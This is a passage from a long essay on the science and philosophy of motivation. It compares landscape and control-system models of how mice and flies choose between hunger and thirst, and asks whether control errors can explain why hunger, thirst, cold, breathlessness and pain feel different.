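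The prediction became less accurate just before a switch, as if the activity were already shifting from one state to the other. No single region seemed to control the switches. This is some evidence against a central selector, but the probes sampled only a small part of the brain and could have missed one. The value signals in the cortex might also influence the state without controlling it.

To explain how the state changes, Richman and colleagues used a landscape with a valley for water, a valley for food and a third for everything else. A point on this landscape stands for the combined activity of many neurons, and its height at position x is

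U(x) = −log[ s × thirst × W(x) + s × hunger × F(x) + O(x) ].

W, F and O are bell-shaped curves centred on the water, food and "other" valleys, and s determines how much hunger and thirst count relative to other needs. (The published formula puts the minus sign inside the logarithm, which can't be right.) Every hundredth of a second, the point moves a little downhill and takes a small random step. When a choice becomes available, the point's position determines what the mouse does. Eating makes the food valley shallower, and drinking does the same to the water valley. When both are shallow enough, the point moves into the third valley and the mouse stops responding.

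In this model, a need changes the odds that the animal will switch but doesn't force it to. With the published shape of the valleys, a mouse that is eating faces a climb of about 0.71 to reach the water valley when its needs are equal. The climb falls to about 0.40 if thirst is twice as large as hunger, and to about 0.17 if it is four times as large. Even then, the food valley exists, and the mouse may stay in it for a while.

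The earlier landscape model by Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues also has valleys and random shaking, but its hill between the valleys shrinks as both needs grow. In Richman and colleagues' formula, doubling both needs lowers both valleys and the hill between them by the same amount, so the climb stays nearly the same. Comparing bouts early in a session, when both needs are strong, with later bouts could help decide between the models.

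The newer model also makes a prediction about waiting. If the needs are equal and the point crosses the hill at a rate ω in each direction, the chance that it is on the other side after a time t is

½ × (1 − e^(−2ωt)).

If this chance is 6% after ten seconds, it is 11% after twenty seconds and 27% after a minute, and it levels off at 50%. So a mouse that waits longer should be more likely to change its choice, even if it hasn't eaten or drunk anything in the meantime. Mice did switch more often after longer gaps, although the measurements scattered widely around the predicted curve.

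Richman and colleagues fitted three numbers in the model to the mice's choices and compared the simulated activity with the recordings, which they hadn't used in the fitting. The simulated point reproduced the fast changes during a switch and the loss of accuracy just before one. They also stimulated thirst neurons while the mice sat quietly with no smells and no spouts. On average, the activity moved towards the pattern that goes with choosing water and faded slowly afterwards, as the model predicted. Again, only some of the bursts of stimulation had a visible effect.

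This last test supports the idea that thirst acts by shifting a lasting state. It supports the exact equations less strongly, because the researchers had to make the slopes 3.3 times steeper to fit the effects of stimulation on behaviour. They suggest that the few mice tested may have differed from the average.

### Which rules survive?

The two models of motivation predict different patterns depending on what else they assume. For a mouse whose needs are nearly equal and whose rewards are equally close, the main possibilities are:

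| Rule | Expected choices |
|---|---|
| Serve the larger need | Regular alternation |
| Switch when the other need is larger by a fixed margin | Bouts of similar length |
| Take the option with the higher value | Regular alternation |
| Compare values with a fresh random error each time | A switch about half the time |
| Drift across a landscape | Short and long bouts, with more switches after a wait |

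The bouts count against the simplest control-systems rule, in which the largest error always determines what the animal does. Adding a margin makes the rule fit better, as in the switching example with food and water four steps apart. But a fixed margin should end a bout at a fairly predictable point, and the mice's bouts ended unpredictably, so a margin that varied at random would fit better still.

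The simplest value rule fails for the same reason. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, if each drop reduces its own need by one unit, the drop that reduces the larger need always gives the larger reward. The mouse should therefore take food until its thirst exceeds its hunger, then water until its hunger exceeds its thirst, and soon alternate at almost every choice. Random errors in the comparison would make the sequence less regular but not produce long bouts, unless the same error lasted from one choice to the next.

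A value rule could still work if it added value to repeating the last choice or subtracted value from switching. Richman and colleagues didn't test such a rule. With some random error, it would produce long, irregular bouts. The adjustment would have to fade with time to explain why waiting leads to more switches, and the lasting brain activity might be how the brain makes it. So the study rules out the idea that mice compare their needs afresh at every choice, but they could still put those needs on a common scale. The study's own model uses a common scale, as did the earlier landscape model.

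### When one need changes another

Hunger and thirst also affect each other before the animal chooses. In fruit flies, Jourjine and colleagues (2016) found four neurons that respond to both. A hormone that signals a shortage of nutrients makes these neurons more active, and concentrated body fluid makes them less active. When they are active, the fly takes more sugar and less water, and when they are quiet, it does the opposite. Two independent thermostats could not link eating and drinking in this way.

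*Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility* (Devineni and Scaplen, 2022) describes a similar arrangement for two nutrients. A shortage of protein activates a pair of dopamine neurons in the fly. One branch of these neurons increases the fly's intake of yeast, which is rich in protein, and another reduces its intake of sugar. Hunger also makes a fly prefer a temperature 2 to 3 °C lower than usual, which saves energy because its metabolism slows in the cold. If the fly has a set point for temperature, hunger shifts it. Still, Devineni and Scaplen conclude that the fly's brain usually senses different shortages by different mechanisms, so separate loops and shared neurons seem to coexist.

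In mice, the effect of hunger on other behaviour depends on whether there is anything to eat. In *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019) put a receptive female into a male's cage for 20 minutes. When food was present, hungrier males spent less time mating. When there was no food, even males that had not eaten for 48 hours spent about as much time mating as well-fed males. Males also ate less while a female was in the cage and made up for it after she left.

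This is hard to reconcile with any model in which strong hunger simply inhibits other drives. It also weakens some of the evidence for Keramati and Gutkin's choice of exponents, since they cite hunger's inhibition of sexual behaviour. In their formula, hunger makes mating less rewarding whether or not there is food in the cage. The males in Burnett and colleagues' study behaved more as if they were comparing the available actions, which included eating only when there was food.

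The type of competitor also matters. Hungry males were less aggressive towards a male intruder, especially when food was present. But a male intruder, unlike a female, didn't reduce how much they ate.

Flies don't follow a fixed order of needs either. In *Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding and courting in Drosophila show contextual flexibility*, Ladd and Simpson (2025) covered male flies in dust, starved them, or put them with a female, in various combinations. The flies showed what Ladd and Simpson call a soft hierarchy. They mostly groomed first, then fed, then courted, but a hungry enough fly would interrupt its grooming to eat. When two activities competed, the flies alternated between them in short bouts. A feeding bout lasted 13.6 seconds on average with no competition and 3.55 seconds when the fly was also dusty and had a female nearby. Grooming bouts shortened much less, from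 12.45 to 9.54 seconds.

The researchers also switched several groups of neurons on or off to look for a centre that affected every kind of choice, and found none. They tested only a few candidates, so such a centre may still exist. One laboratory strain of fly groomed so much more than another that grooming dominated most contests between its needs, which suggests that inherited differences can change how needs trade off against each other.

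*A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict* (Bodas, Demirci et al., 2026) gives the most detailed account of how one need can change another. Each male fly had to cross an electrified floor to reach food. About 70% of flies starved for a day crossed within five minutes, compared with a small fraction of well-fed flies. Starved flies that couldn't smell food avoided the shocks just as well-fed flies did.

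The researchers traced this to a chain of three groups of neurons. The first releases the signalling molecule leucokinin when the fly is hungry. The second responds to the smell of food, and leucokinin strengthens that response but has no effect on its own. So hunger multiplies the effect of the smell instead of adding to it, much as need multiplies learned value in Millidge and colleagues' reward bases. The second group inhibits the third, which responds to shocks and makes the fly avoid them. Activating the second group in well-fed flies made them cross the shocks too, but only when they could smell food.

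Bodas and colleagues found that the third group's response to shocks was much weaker in starved flies that could smell food. If the two drives were simply weighed against each other, the desire for food would outweigh the avoidance of shocks without weakening the avoidance signal. One explanation is that hunger might make the shock itself seem less bad. But the third group's activity may reflect the urge to retreat more than the harm from the shock, in which case its weaker response would just mean that the desire for food had overridden that urge. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to record closer to the sensors that detect the shock, but how flies detect shocks is still poorly understood.

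## Can a vector of errors explain why hunger, thirst and cold feel different?

A vector of errors can explain how an animal distinguishes hunger, thirst and cold, but not why each feels the way it does. The vector is also only weak evidence for control systems, because an agent with a single utility function needs the same one.

### What one number leaves out

Suppose one person has a hunger of 3 and a thirst of 4, and another has the reverse. Each person's errors add up to 7, and each is at a straight-line distance of 5 from the set point. But the first mostly wants a drink and the second mostly wants a meal, so they don't feel the same. If discomfort were only the sum or the distance, they would. A theory that identifies discomfort with the whole vector avoids this problem, because (3, 4) and (4, 3) are different vectors.

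Giving the needs different weights doesn't prevent ties. If hunger counts double, these two people's totals become 10 and 11, but someone with a hunger of 4 and a thirst of 2 also scores 10. Any rule that changes smoothly with both errors will produce ties like this.

Whole-number errors can be combined into one number without ties. If each error runs from 0 to 9, ten times the hunger plus the thirst gives 34 for the first person and 43 for the second, and the digits show both needs. But this number is a bad measure of discomfort, because it makes a hunger of 1 with no thirst (10) worse than a thirst of 9 with no hunger (9). A small misreading can also badly distort a need. A brain that misread 40 as 39 would register a thirst of 9 instead of 0.

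A utility theorist can accept all this. The state of the body is the input to the utility function, and the two people have different inputs that produce the same output. The theorist doesn't have to claim that the output is all they experience, because their experience could also reflect the inputs.

A utility maximiser needs the list of errors, because an agent that knew only that its distance from the set point was 5 wouldn't know whether to look for food or water.

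The argument therefore refutes only the view that discomfort is just a quantity, which few people hold. It also shows that whatever produces these feelings must have separate information about each need. It doesn't show that each need has its own control loop, since Keramati and Gutkin's agent also keeps a list of errors but learns from a single reward.

### Four ways to tell hunger from thirst

The simplest explanation, from Slime Mold Time Mold, is that each of these feelings is the error of a different governor. Their example is a sick person who feels hot and cold at once. A single error could distinguish heat from cold by its sign, with +2 for too hot and −2 for too cold, but in this person the two would cancel to 0 and the person would feel fine. A vector with two entries, (2, 2), can represent both feelings. The example supports a vector but not separate governors, because the two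 signals could come from two sensors in a single loop.

Separate errors need not produce different kinds of feeling, though. A house with thermostats upstairs and downstairs has two errors, both of temperature. Someone who burns both hands has two pains of much the same kind. Hunger and thirst must differ in some further way, perhaps in what their governors control or what they make a person do.

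A plain list of errors also leaves out how similar the feelings are. Slime Mold Time Mold think there may be dozens of kinds of hunger, including one for salt. A craving for salt seems more like a craving for sugar than like being cold. But if the vector lists salt hunger, sugar hunger and cold, then (1, 0, 0) is as far from (0, 1, 0) as it is from (0, 0, 1). To explain why the two cravings are alike, we would have to add facts about the governors. The idea that these feelings are errors is also still a hypothesis. Slime Mold Time Mold say researchers have yet to confirm that thirst is the error of a governor for blood concentration.

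Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, argues that an animal has to distinguish its needs by quality because they have no common denominator. In *Précis of The Hidden Spring* (2021), he describes an animal with 5/10 of fear and 9/10 of sleepiness. If it combined these into a "total need" of 14/20, it might wrongly treat sleep as a sufficient response. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026), Solms, Grimbly and colleagues imagine an animal in a burning building with 8/10 of overheating and 8/10 of suffocation. If it cared only about the total of 16/20, it could reduce that to 8/20 by getting away from the flames but still suffocate.

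This objection works against adding needs up, but not against every way of combining them. Suppose the animal has a 20% chance of surviving the heat and, independently, a 20% chance of surviving the smoke. Its chance of surviving both is 4%. Getting away from the flames raises that to 20%, and finding fresh air as well raises it to 100%. The chance of survival is one number, and an animal that maximised it would still look for air after escaping the flames. Solms and colleagues come close to this utility theorist's reply in a footnote, where they grant that an agent must use a single criterion to choose between plans, provided that its model keeps the needs distinct.

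Solms also argues that this separation explains why needs have felt qualities. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (Solms, 2019) compares these qualities to colour coding or flavouring. The brain needs such a code because priorities change. Hunger may matter more than fatigue up to a point, and less beyond it. In a comment reported in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell says that thirst and tiredness both feel bad, but an animal must not mistake one for the other.

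"Quality" can mean either a difference in kind or the way something feels. Solms and colleagues compare needs to weight and height, which differ in kind and not just in amount. But a doctor can record weight and height in separate columns without producing any feeling. Solms and colleagues are wise to say only that the separateness of needs might be the evolutionary basis of felt qualities. They still have to explain why an animal feels the brain's code for thirst, when the brain could use that code without any feeling.

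In *What the Body Commands* (2015), the philosopher Colin Klein gives a richer account of why these feelings differ. He argues that sensations such as hunger, thirst and pain are commands. Hunger is a command to eat, thirst is a command to drink, and pain in an ankle is a command to protect that ankle. This explains why the pains in the two burnt hands feel alike, since both are the same command about different parts of the body. It also explains why cravings for salt and sugar are alike, since both are commands to eat.

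Some commands, however, seem too similar to explain why the feelings that go with them differ. Nausea and fullness both tell a person to stop eating, but they feel quite different. Klein could reply that nausea also commands the person to vomit, but the theory would then need a different command for every distinct feeling. A command also doesn't have to be unpleasant. A red light, for example, commands drivers to stop without hurting them. Klein himself distinguishes a pain from the suffering it causes. In pain asymbolia, a rare condition, people with brain damage say they feel pain but don't seem to mind it.

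Byrnes makes a similar distinction in the wiring of the brain. He thinks the AgRP hunger neurons influence the conscious sensation of hunger by one route and the systems that make hunger bad and eating good by another. He is unsure what the routes are, but suggests the insular cortex for the first and dopamine neurons in the midbrain for the second. He likewise describes anxiety as a combination of a conscious feeling, involuntary attention to that feeling, physical arousal and negative valence. Valence is how good or bad a state is for whoever is in it, apart from its other qualities.

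If Byrnes is right, the sensation and the valence should sometimes occur separately, and this does seem to happen. A person who is fasting may notice hunger without minding it much, and an overtired toddler may be miserable without knowing what is wrong. The experiments on thirst neurons also fit. Mice pressed a lever to turn off the stimulation, which shows that they disliked it but not that they felt thirsty. The better evidence for thirst is that the same stimulation made them drink.

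Of the four accounts, Byrnes's seems the most promising, because it allows one signal to identify the need and another to make it unpleasant. It fits either family of models because it uses a vector to tell needs apart and allows a single scale for how bad they are. But it takes for granted that the sensory signal for hunger feels like hunger.

### Do all discomforts share one unpleasantness?

Byrnes's distinction does not settle whether the badness of hunger is the same as the badness of cold. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *Valence and Value* (2018) that it is. In his view, valence is a single kind of mental representation of how good or bad something is. Hunger, thirst and cold would then involve different sensations but represent badness in the same way, which would help explain how people compare them.

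A vector of errors could represent both what the needs share and how they differ, because it has a length and a direction. The vector (3, 4) equals 5 × (0.6, 0.8), and (4, 3) equals 5 × (0.8, 0.6). The length could correspond to how bad the person feels and the direction to the mixture of needs. Someone at (6, 8) would then have the same mixture as someone at (3, 4) but feel twice as bad. Nobody knows whether unpleasantness follows straight-line distance, but the example shows that needs can share an element without feeling alike.

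*Conscious experience and emotion* presents a theory that also derives the pleasantness of experience from one variable, the energy level of the system behind attention, which has its own set point. That could explain why hunger and cold are both unpleasant, but something else would have to explain why they feel different.

Other philosophers have looked for a common feeling in their own experience and found none. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), could find nothing common to all pleasures except that they seemed desirable. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), also denied that pleasures share a distinctive quality. He thought pains are alike in that people don't want them while they have them. If he is right, thirst and cold are unpleasant because people dislike them, not because both contain the same unpleasant sensation.

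Slime Mold Time Mold are close to this view. They write that there is "no anti-happiness", and that a person who feels unhappy either lacks happiness or has some specific error, such as fear or shame. This fits poorly with their theory of happiness, in which relief from any need adds to the same happiness. A drink and a warm fire must then add to one total, which requires a common scale for relief, even if there isn't one for discomfort.

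Introspection may be a poor way to settle the matter. In *The Limits of Well-Being* (1992), the philosopher Shelly Kagan suggested that pleasantness might be like the volume of a sound. Nobody can hear loudness by itself, and a loud violin doesn't sound like a loud drum, but loudness is a real dimension of both. Someone who listened for loudness as a separate sound would wrongly conclude that it didn't exist.

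How people trade one discomfort for another doesn't settle the question either. Cabanac's volunteers may have balanced cold against fatigue because both felt unpleasant in the same way, or because they preferred some combinations of the two to others.

Drugs might provide a better test. Some patients who take morphine say that they still feel pain but it no longer bothers them. If one drug stopped hunger, thirst and cold from being unpleasant but left them recognisable, all three would probably depend on a shared mechanism. If each needed a different drug, that would suggest separate mechanisms. A single drug that worked on all three still wouldn't prove that they share a feeling, since Parfit could say that it only stops people from disliking their sensations. A shared mechanism seems fairly likely, given that Shizgal and Conover's rats added the reward value of electrical stimulation to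 that of sugar water and to that of salt water. It is much harder to tell whether there is also a shared feeling.

### Two crossed wires

If a surgeon swapped only the inputs to a man's hunger and thirst channels, the signal that his blood was too concentrated would go to the hunger channel, and he would eat. Dry, salty food would concentrate his blood further, strengthening the signal and making him eat more. He would presumably say he felt hungry, though his body needed water.

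Now suppose that she swaps the outputs too. The channel that used to carry hunger now responds to concentrated blood and makes him look for water, while the old thirst channel responds to a lack of energy and makes him look for food. He eats and drinks normally. But when his blood becomes too concentrated, he might feel thirst, or he might have the feeling he used to have when he needed food, even though it now makes him look for water.

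A vector of errors can't explain why hunger, thirst and cold feel different, because it contains only the sizes of the errors and their positions in a list. The order of the list is a convention, so swapping two entries along with their labels doesn't change the information. If surgery crossed the wires for hunger and thirst in an adult and left his memories intact, he might notice that thirst now felt like hunger, but someone whose wires had been crossed since birth would have nothing to compare the feeling with.

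The man's experience could depend on the neurons that carry the signal or on the job the signal does. Slime Mold Time Mold seem to favour the second explanation, arguing that a creature using the same algorithms for the same purpose probably doesn't have a notably different experience. Klein's theory suggests the same, since the old hunger channel now commands the man to drink. Solms mentions an experiment that gives this view some support. When researchers redirected the optic nerve to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, the animals learned to see with that part. This shows that brain tissue can take on a new job, but the animals couldn't report whether light looked normal to them.

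Solms and colleagues argue that if one person's red became another's green, neither would behave differently, but people whose pleasure and pain were swapped would make choices that soon killed them. They concede that this shows only that if such a state is conscious, its function limits how it can feel. The function also limits only whether the state feels good or bad. Hunger and thirst are both unpleasant, so swapping them completely is more like swapping red and green. The artificial agent that Solms and colleagues describe has three needs in a simulated world. If a programmer swapped the labels of two of them throughout its program, the agent would make exactly the same moves.

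The view that the job determines the feeling is more plausible if it includes everything that accompanies a need. Thirst comes with a dry mouth, hunger with an empty stomach, and cold with shivering and goose pimples. Swapping two error channels would not change these, and they may be much of what people recognise as thirst or hunger, so the man with crossed wires might notice very little. But a dry mouth is a sensation too, and the view would still have to explain why it feels different from an empty stomach.

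### Why there is any feeling at all

Explaining why hunger and thirst feel different is easier than explaining why each feels as it does, or why an animal feels anything. A vector helps explain the difference because it keeps a separate error for each need, and an animal that couldn't tell its needs apart would often do the wrong thing. To explain why thirst feels like thirst, a theory has to add an account of what the signal does or of the neurons that carry it, but neither account explains why the animal feels anything.

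Slime Mold Time Mold don't claim to explain why hunger, thirst and cold feel different. They count an error signal as an emotion if it drives behaviour and is in conscious awareness, so their definition assumes consciousness without explaining it.

Solms more ambitiously tries to answer a question the philosopher David Chalmers asked in 1995, which is why the brain's processing of information doesn't go on "in the dark", without any experience. Solms replies that this is a fair question about vision or memory, which can work unconsciously, but not about feeling, because a feeling can't exist without being felt. He doesn't think every control system feels something. He denies that thermostats are conscious and notes that the body regulates blood pressure without any feeling. In his view, feelings are useful when an animal has several needs and can't predict what its actions will do. For example,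 a person escaping a smoke-filled room can use the growing or fading sense of suffocation to choose a direction.

This explains why an animal would benefit from a signal that tracks how well it is doing. But if "feeling" means something conscious, Chalmers can ask why the signal has to be a feeling. Solms admits that nonconscious signals could conceivably do the same job. He compares this to walking, which doesn't require legs even though many animals use them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because anyone who understands how legs move can see why the animal walks, but nobody can yet see from the workings of an error signal why it should feel like anything.

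Solms also writes in his précis that damage to just two cubic millimetres of the upper brainstem can abolish consciousness, while children born without a cortex still respond with apparent emotion. He concludes from this evidence that feeling is the basic form of consciousness and that the brainstem produces it. Even if he is right about the location, that doesn't explain why activity there feels like anything, or why some of it feels like thirst.

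### Adding up an animal's discomforts

People who care for animals can't wait for an answer to Chalmers, so Slime Mold Time Mold suggest that they ask which specific feelings an animal has rather than whether it is conscious. By their account, anything that controls danger feels fear, and anything that controls injury feels pain. Cows and rats almost certainly feel both, because their brains are similar to human brains and they behave much as people do when afraid or hurt.

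They contrast this with an imaginary arthropod that freezes for exactly 2.5 seconds whenever a shadow passes over it and ignores every other threat. It has a fixed response and no error to reduce, so it probably feels nothing like human fear. An experimenter could look for this difference by blocking an animal's usual escape route. An animal that controls danger should try another way out, while one with a fixed response should repeat its usual movement.

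But finding a control loop doesn't show that an animal has feelings. Byrnes asks whether Slime Mold Time Mold would extend moral concern to the metal strip in a thermostat. One reader of the series objected that plants in salty ground increase their defences against salt, much as a thermostat turns on a furnace. Slime Mold Time Mold conclude that nearly all animals have some kind of emotion because they have feedback loops. This skips a condition in their own definition, that the error has to be in conscious awareness. Their argument is stronger for cows and rats, where it also relies on similarity to people.

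Even for those animals, they don't propose a way to add different discomforts together. Suppose a farmer moves a hen from a cold pen with plenty of food to a warmer one with less. Her hunger error rises from 1 to 4 and her cold error falls from 6 to 4. She is worse off if we add the errors, since the total rises from 7 to 8, but better off if we use straight-line distance, which falls from about 6.1 to 5.7. The vector fully describes the change in her errors, but it doesn't show whether the move helped her.

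The hen's choice might show whether hunger or cold feels worse to her, but it isn't clear that it measures discomfort. Slime Mold Time Mold distinguish the size of an error from the strength of the governor, and they think the governor's vote depends on both, though they don't know the formula. If the two are multiplied, a hunger error of 5 with a strength of 1 gives 5 votes, a cold error of 2 with a strength of 3 gives 6, and the hen goes to the warm pen. If her discomfort is the error, as Slime Mold Time Mold say, she goes there even though hunger feels worse to her than cold. If discomfort is whatever drives her choice, then it is the vote, and their claim that feelings are errors needs changing.

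Until someone can measure the errors, they say, researchers can only rank drives by making them compete. Rankings can't be added, so someone who knows that a hen would relieve cold before hunger, and hunger before thirst, still doesn't know whether cold is worse for her than hunger and thirst together. A researcher could find out by letting her choose between a warm pen without food or water and a cold pen with both. That would give an exchange rate for that hen in those conditions.

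Solms also thinks that animals don't feel all their needs at once. In the 2026 paper, he and his colleagues give the example of a lecturer who feels the need to urinate only when the lecture is over, unless the need becomes acute. If hens are similar, a hen with errors of 3 for hunger, 4 for thirst and 8 for cold might mostly feel cold. Adding up the three errors would then exaggerate how much she was suffering at that moment, although it might be a good guide to how much danger she was in.

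If Carruthers is right that discomforts share a single valence, a hen's discomforts can in principle be added up, though the total may be hard to measure. Otherwise, any total depends on someone's judgement about how much cold should count against how much hunger. Comparing different animals is even harder. Doubling all of a hen's discomforts would leave her choices between food and warmth unchanged, so we can't tell from those choices whether she suffers more than a cow.

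If a new pen reduces the hen's hunger from 4 to 3 and her cold from 4 to 2, and makes nothing else worse, she is better off by any sensible rule. The farmer needs an exchange rate between discomforts only when relieving one makes another worse.

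## Do felt discomforts match control errors one for one?

Felt discomforts don't match control errors one for one if the errors are simple, such as too little oxygen in the blood. The match improves if the error is in a quantity that the brain works out from several sensors. But appealing to such a quantity helps only if someone can say in advance what it is.

### Rats at a fork

Rats can tell at least two of their needs apart. In 1933, ten years before publishing his drive-reduction theory, Clark Hull trained rats in a maze with two paths to the same goal box. When a rat was hungry, one path led to food in the box, and when it was thirsty, the other led to water there. The rats slowly learned to pick the right path. The maze looked the same every day, so they must have been choosing by the state of their own bodies.

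In 1935 the psychologist Robert Leeper put the food and water in separate places, and his rats learned much faster than Hull's. Their task was easier because a rat that knew where both were could go to the one it wanted. In Hull's experiment both paths led to the same box, so the rats had to use hunger as a signal, as they might use a light or a tone. Hull's experiment is therefore better evidence that a rat can tell hunger from thirst.

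Neither experiment shows how the needs felt. The rats could have used a dry mouth or an empty stomach as a cue, and telling two states apart may not require feeling them. For example, some people with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects they say they can't see.

### Four ways to be wrong

If feelings such as hunger, thirst and fear simply are control errors, as Slime Mold Time Mold hold, every such error should have its own feeling, and every feeling its own error. That could be wrong in four ways:

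- Several errors could produce one feeling.
- One control system could produce several feelings.
- An error could produce no feeling.
- A feeling could occur without an error.

### Two thirsts, one name

Bleeding makes people thirsty, although it hardly changes the concentration of their blood. Water and salt leave together, so someone who loses one litre of blood out of five still has blood at about 290 milliosmoles per kilogram, and a control loop that sensed only concentration would register no error.

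Thirst has at least two causes. Concentrated blood makes an animal look for pure water, while lost blood volume makes it look for both water and salt. In *The cellular basis of distinct thirst modalities*, Pool and colleagues (2020) found that each kind of thirst in mice activated its own combination of neuron types, and that switching on the corresponding neurons with light made the mice drink as if they had that kind of thirst. *Anatomical Organization of the Rat Subfornical Organ* describes two non-overlapping groups of these neurons, although NeuWrite West's *The different thirst neurons (and why we sometimes prefer water over Gatorade)* notes that some cells respond to both kinds of thirst.

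Yuki Oka, one of the researchers, says in Caltech's *The Brain Quenches Thirst in Different Ways* that thirst is "a multimodal sensation caused by distinct stimuli". The experiments show distinct signals and drinking behaviour, but mice can't report what they feel. People use one word for both thirsts. Slime Mold Time Mold wouldn't count this against there being two sensations, because they think cultures group emotions under whatever names are practical. They suggest that desert mice, which get nearly all their water from seeds, might have a single word for hungry and thirsty if they could talk. One reader of the series found it "a bit spooky" to have had two sensations without realising.

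To test whether people have two distinct feelings of thirst, one for each error, researchers could make volunteers thirsty with a salty infusion on some days and a diuretic on others, without saying which, and ask them to sort the days by how the thirst felt. Volunteers who got no more than half right would probably have one feeling for both errors. Better scores would be harder to interpret, because people who have lost fluid may also feel dizzy when they stand up, and volunteers could use that to identify the diuretic days.

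### Short of air

Breathing is easier to study, because people can say what they feel while a machine controls their breathing. In *Hypoxic and hypercapnic drives to breathe generate equivalent levels of air hunger*, Moosavi, Golestanian and colleagues (2003) gave volunteers either too little oxygen with normal carbon dioxide, or too much carbon dioxide with plenty of oxygen. Sometimes the volunteers breathed freely, which showed how strongly each condition drove them to breathe. At other times a ventilator kept their breathing fixed so that they couldn't respond. When low oxygen and high carbon dioxide drove breathing equally, they caused equally strong air hunger, the feeling at the end of a long breath-hold. This doesn't prove that the two felt the same, although people use the same name for both.

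A control theorist can reply that there is only one error here. *Physiology of nitrogen* describes air hunger as arising when a person's breathing seems to fall short of what the body requires. Suppose the body needs 6 litres of air a minute at rest, and each extra millimetre of mercury (mmHg) of carbon dioxide pressure in the blood adds 2 litres. At 4 mmHg above normal, the body needs 14 litres. If a ventilator delivers 6, the shortfall is 8. If low oxygen, rather than carbon dioxide, raises the requirement to 14, the shortfall is also 8, and the person should feel the same air hunger.

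This reply makes the risky prediction that bigger breaths should bring relief even if they don't improve oxygen and carbon dioxide levels in the blood, and they do bring relief. In 1954 the physiologist Ward Fowler asked people to hold their breath until they had to stop, then gave them a few breaths of a gas too stale to improve those levels. They felt better and could hold their breath again. Straining muscles don't explain air hunger either. Physiologists at Harvard and in Australia completely paralysed one another and still felt it when they inhaled carbon dioxide.

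Air hunger is only one kind of breathlessness, though. *Interactions Between Dyspnea and the Brain Processing of Nociceptive Stimuli* distinguishes it from the sense of effort people get when something makes it hard to breathe in. *Equine Welfare during Exercise* traces effort to voluntary commands to the breathing muscles, and air hunger to a mismatch between automatic commands and how far the lungs inflate. People with asthma also report chest tightness. In 2002 a group that included Moosavi and the physiologist Robert Banzett narrowed the airways of people with asthma and let a ventilator do the work of breathing. The sense of effort eased, but the tightness remained.

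If breathing is one control system, it produces at least three feelings. Slime Mold Time Mold could answer, perhaps rightly, that it is three systems, with effort as the error of a governor that saves energy and tightness as the error of one that protects the airways. But if every new feeling is a reason to add a governor, no system could ever be found to produce more than one. A governor should also have a variable, a target and some behaviour that brings the variable back to the target. Effort meets this standard fairly well, since people slow down when breathing is hard work. Tightness is less convincing, because the only obvious response is to get away from smoke or pollen.

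The same difficulty arises with a patient known as SM, whose damaged amygdala (a brain region important for fear) leaves her almost fearless. She still feels something terrible when she inhales a lot of carbon dioxide. Slime Mold Time Mold take this as strong evidence that suffocation and fear are separate emotions from separate drives, but the researchers who tested her in 2013 reported that she felt fear and panicked. Whether the case involves one feeling or two depends on which description is right.

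### Errors that nobody feels

The body regulates the copper in its blood, but nobody feels short of copper, and people don't usually feel that their blood pressure is too high. Slime Mold Time Mold exclude such cases because they count only errors that drive outward behaviour and reach awareness. That restriction is reasonable, but it means these cases can't be used as evidence against their view.

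Oxygen is a better test, because behaviour could correct the error. *Acute dyspnea in the emergency department* reports that when healthy people's breathing is constrained and their carbon dioxide is normal, low oxygen causes air hunger only if its pressure in the blood falls below about 60 mmHg. The usual pressure is about 95. A rise of 4 mmHg in carbon dioxide, from a normal level of about 40, causes the same discomfort. Someone who walks into a room full of nitrogen still breathes out carbon dioxide as usual, so they may collapse without warning, even though they could easily have walked out.

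The shortfall in breathing can explain this too, because low oxygen barely raises the drive to breathe until it is severe. The brain apparently uses carbon dioxide to detect most of the danger. This works when carbon dioxide builds up as an animal suffocates, which nearly always happened before people began filling rooms with nitrogen. One reader of Slime Mold Time Mold's series bought a carbon dioxide monitor and learned to recognise the mental fog and headaches that came with high readings, so whether a person notices an error may depend partly on practice.

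Slime Mold Time Mold argue that people probably have no governor for vitamin C, because sailors with scurvy didn't crave lemons, as far as anyone knows. On its own, this argument would rule out unfelt errors, since any missing feeling would be taken to mean a missing governor. But they also give a reason that doesn't depend on what people feel. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, and most human diets contain enough, so there was little selection pressure for a governor to evolve.

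Thirst is a harder case for the view that felt discomforts match control errors one for one, even though it is its proponents' main example. Thirst fades before the error in blood concentration does. According to Neuroscience News' *How Gut Neurons Communicate With the Brain to Control Thirst*, sensors in the gut detect the change in concentration before it reaches the general bloodstream.

Thirst might instead be the error the brain predicts will remain once swallowed water is absorbed, as the early response of thirst neurons suggests. If so, swallowing water that is never absorbed should relieve thirst only briefly. In the 1930s the physiologist R. T. Bellows studied dogs whose swallowed water ran out through an opening in the gullet. They drank, stopped as if satisfied, and soon began drinking again. A predicted error explains this well if the brain corrects its prediction when the water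 fails to arrive.

### Pain without distress

If a feeling is only an error, its strength and unpleasantness should rise and fall together. In pain asymbolia, they seem not to. In 1988 the neurologist Marcelo Berthier and his colleagues described six patients with this condition, all with damage to the insular cortex. The patients recognised painful stimuli as painful but showed little or no distress and didn't protect themselves properly.

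This suggests that pain, like hunger in Byrnes's account, reaches awareness by one route and becomes unpleasant by another. If a single error signal both identified pain and drove people away from it, patients would not recognise pain without trying to escape it. But the patients also failed to react to threatening gestures, which don't hurt, and Klein has argued from this that they have lost a general concern for their bodies. If he is right, asymbolia still shows that people can recognise pain without distress, but not that pain has its own unpleasantness which brain damage can remove.

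Slime Mold Time Mold cite Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare genetic condition who described childbirth as "a tickle". They say she can tell when she has been cut or burned but doesn't mind. She is a doubtful example of this, because she has also said she sometimes noticed a burn only from the smell.

Healthy people show a milder form of the same separation. In *The affective dimension of laboratory dyspnea*, volunteers breathed as hard as they could in one test and felt air hunger in others, then rated how intense and how unpleasant each was. Maximal breathing work was less unpleasant than moderate air hunger, and every volunteer would rather have repeated the breathing work. When air hunger became intolerable, its unpleasantness rating averaged 1.09 times its intensity rating. So intensity alone doesn't determine how bad breathlessness feels. Slime Mold Time Mold could let each governor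 convert the size of its error into unpleasantness at a different rate, but they would then need a common scale of unpleasantness, which their theory doesn't have.

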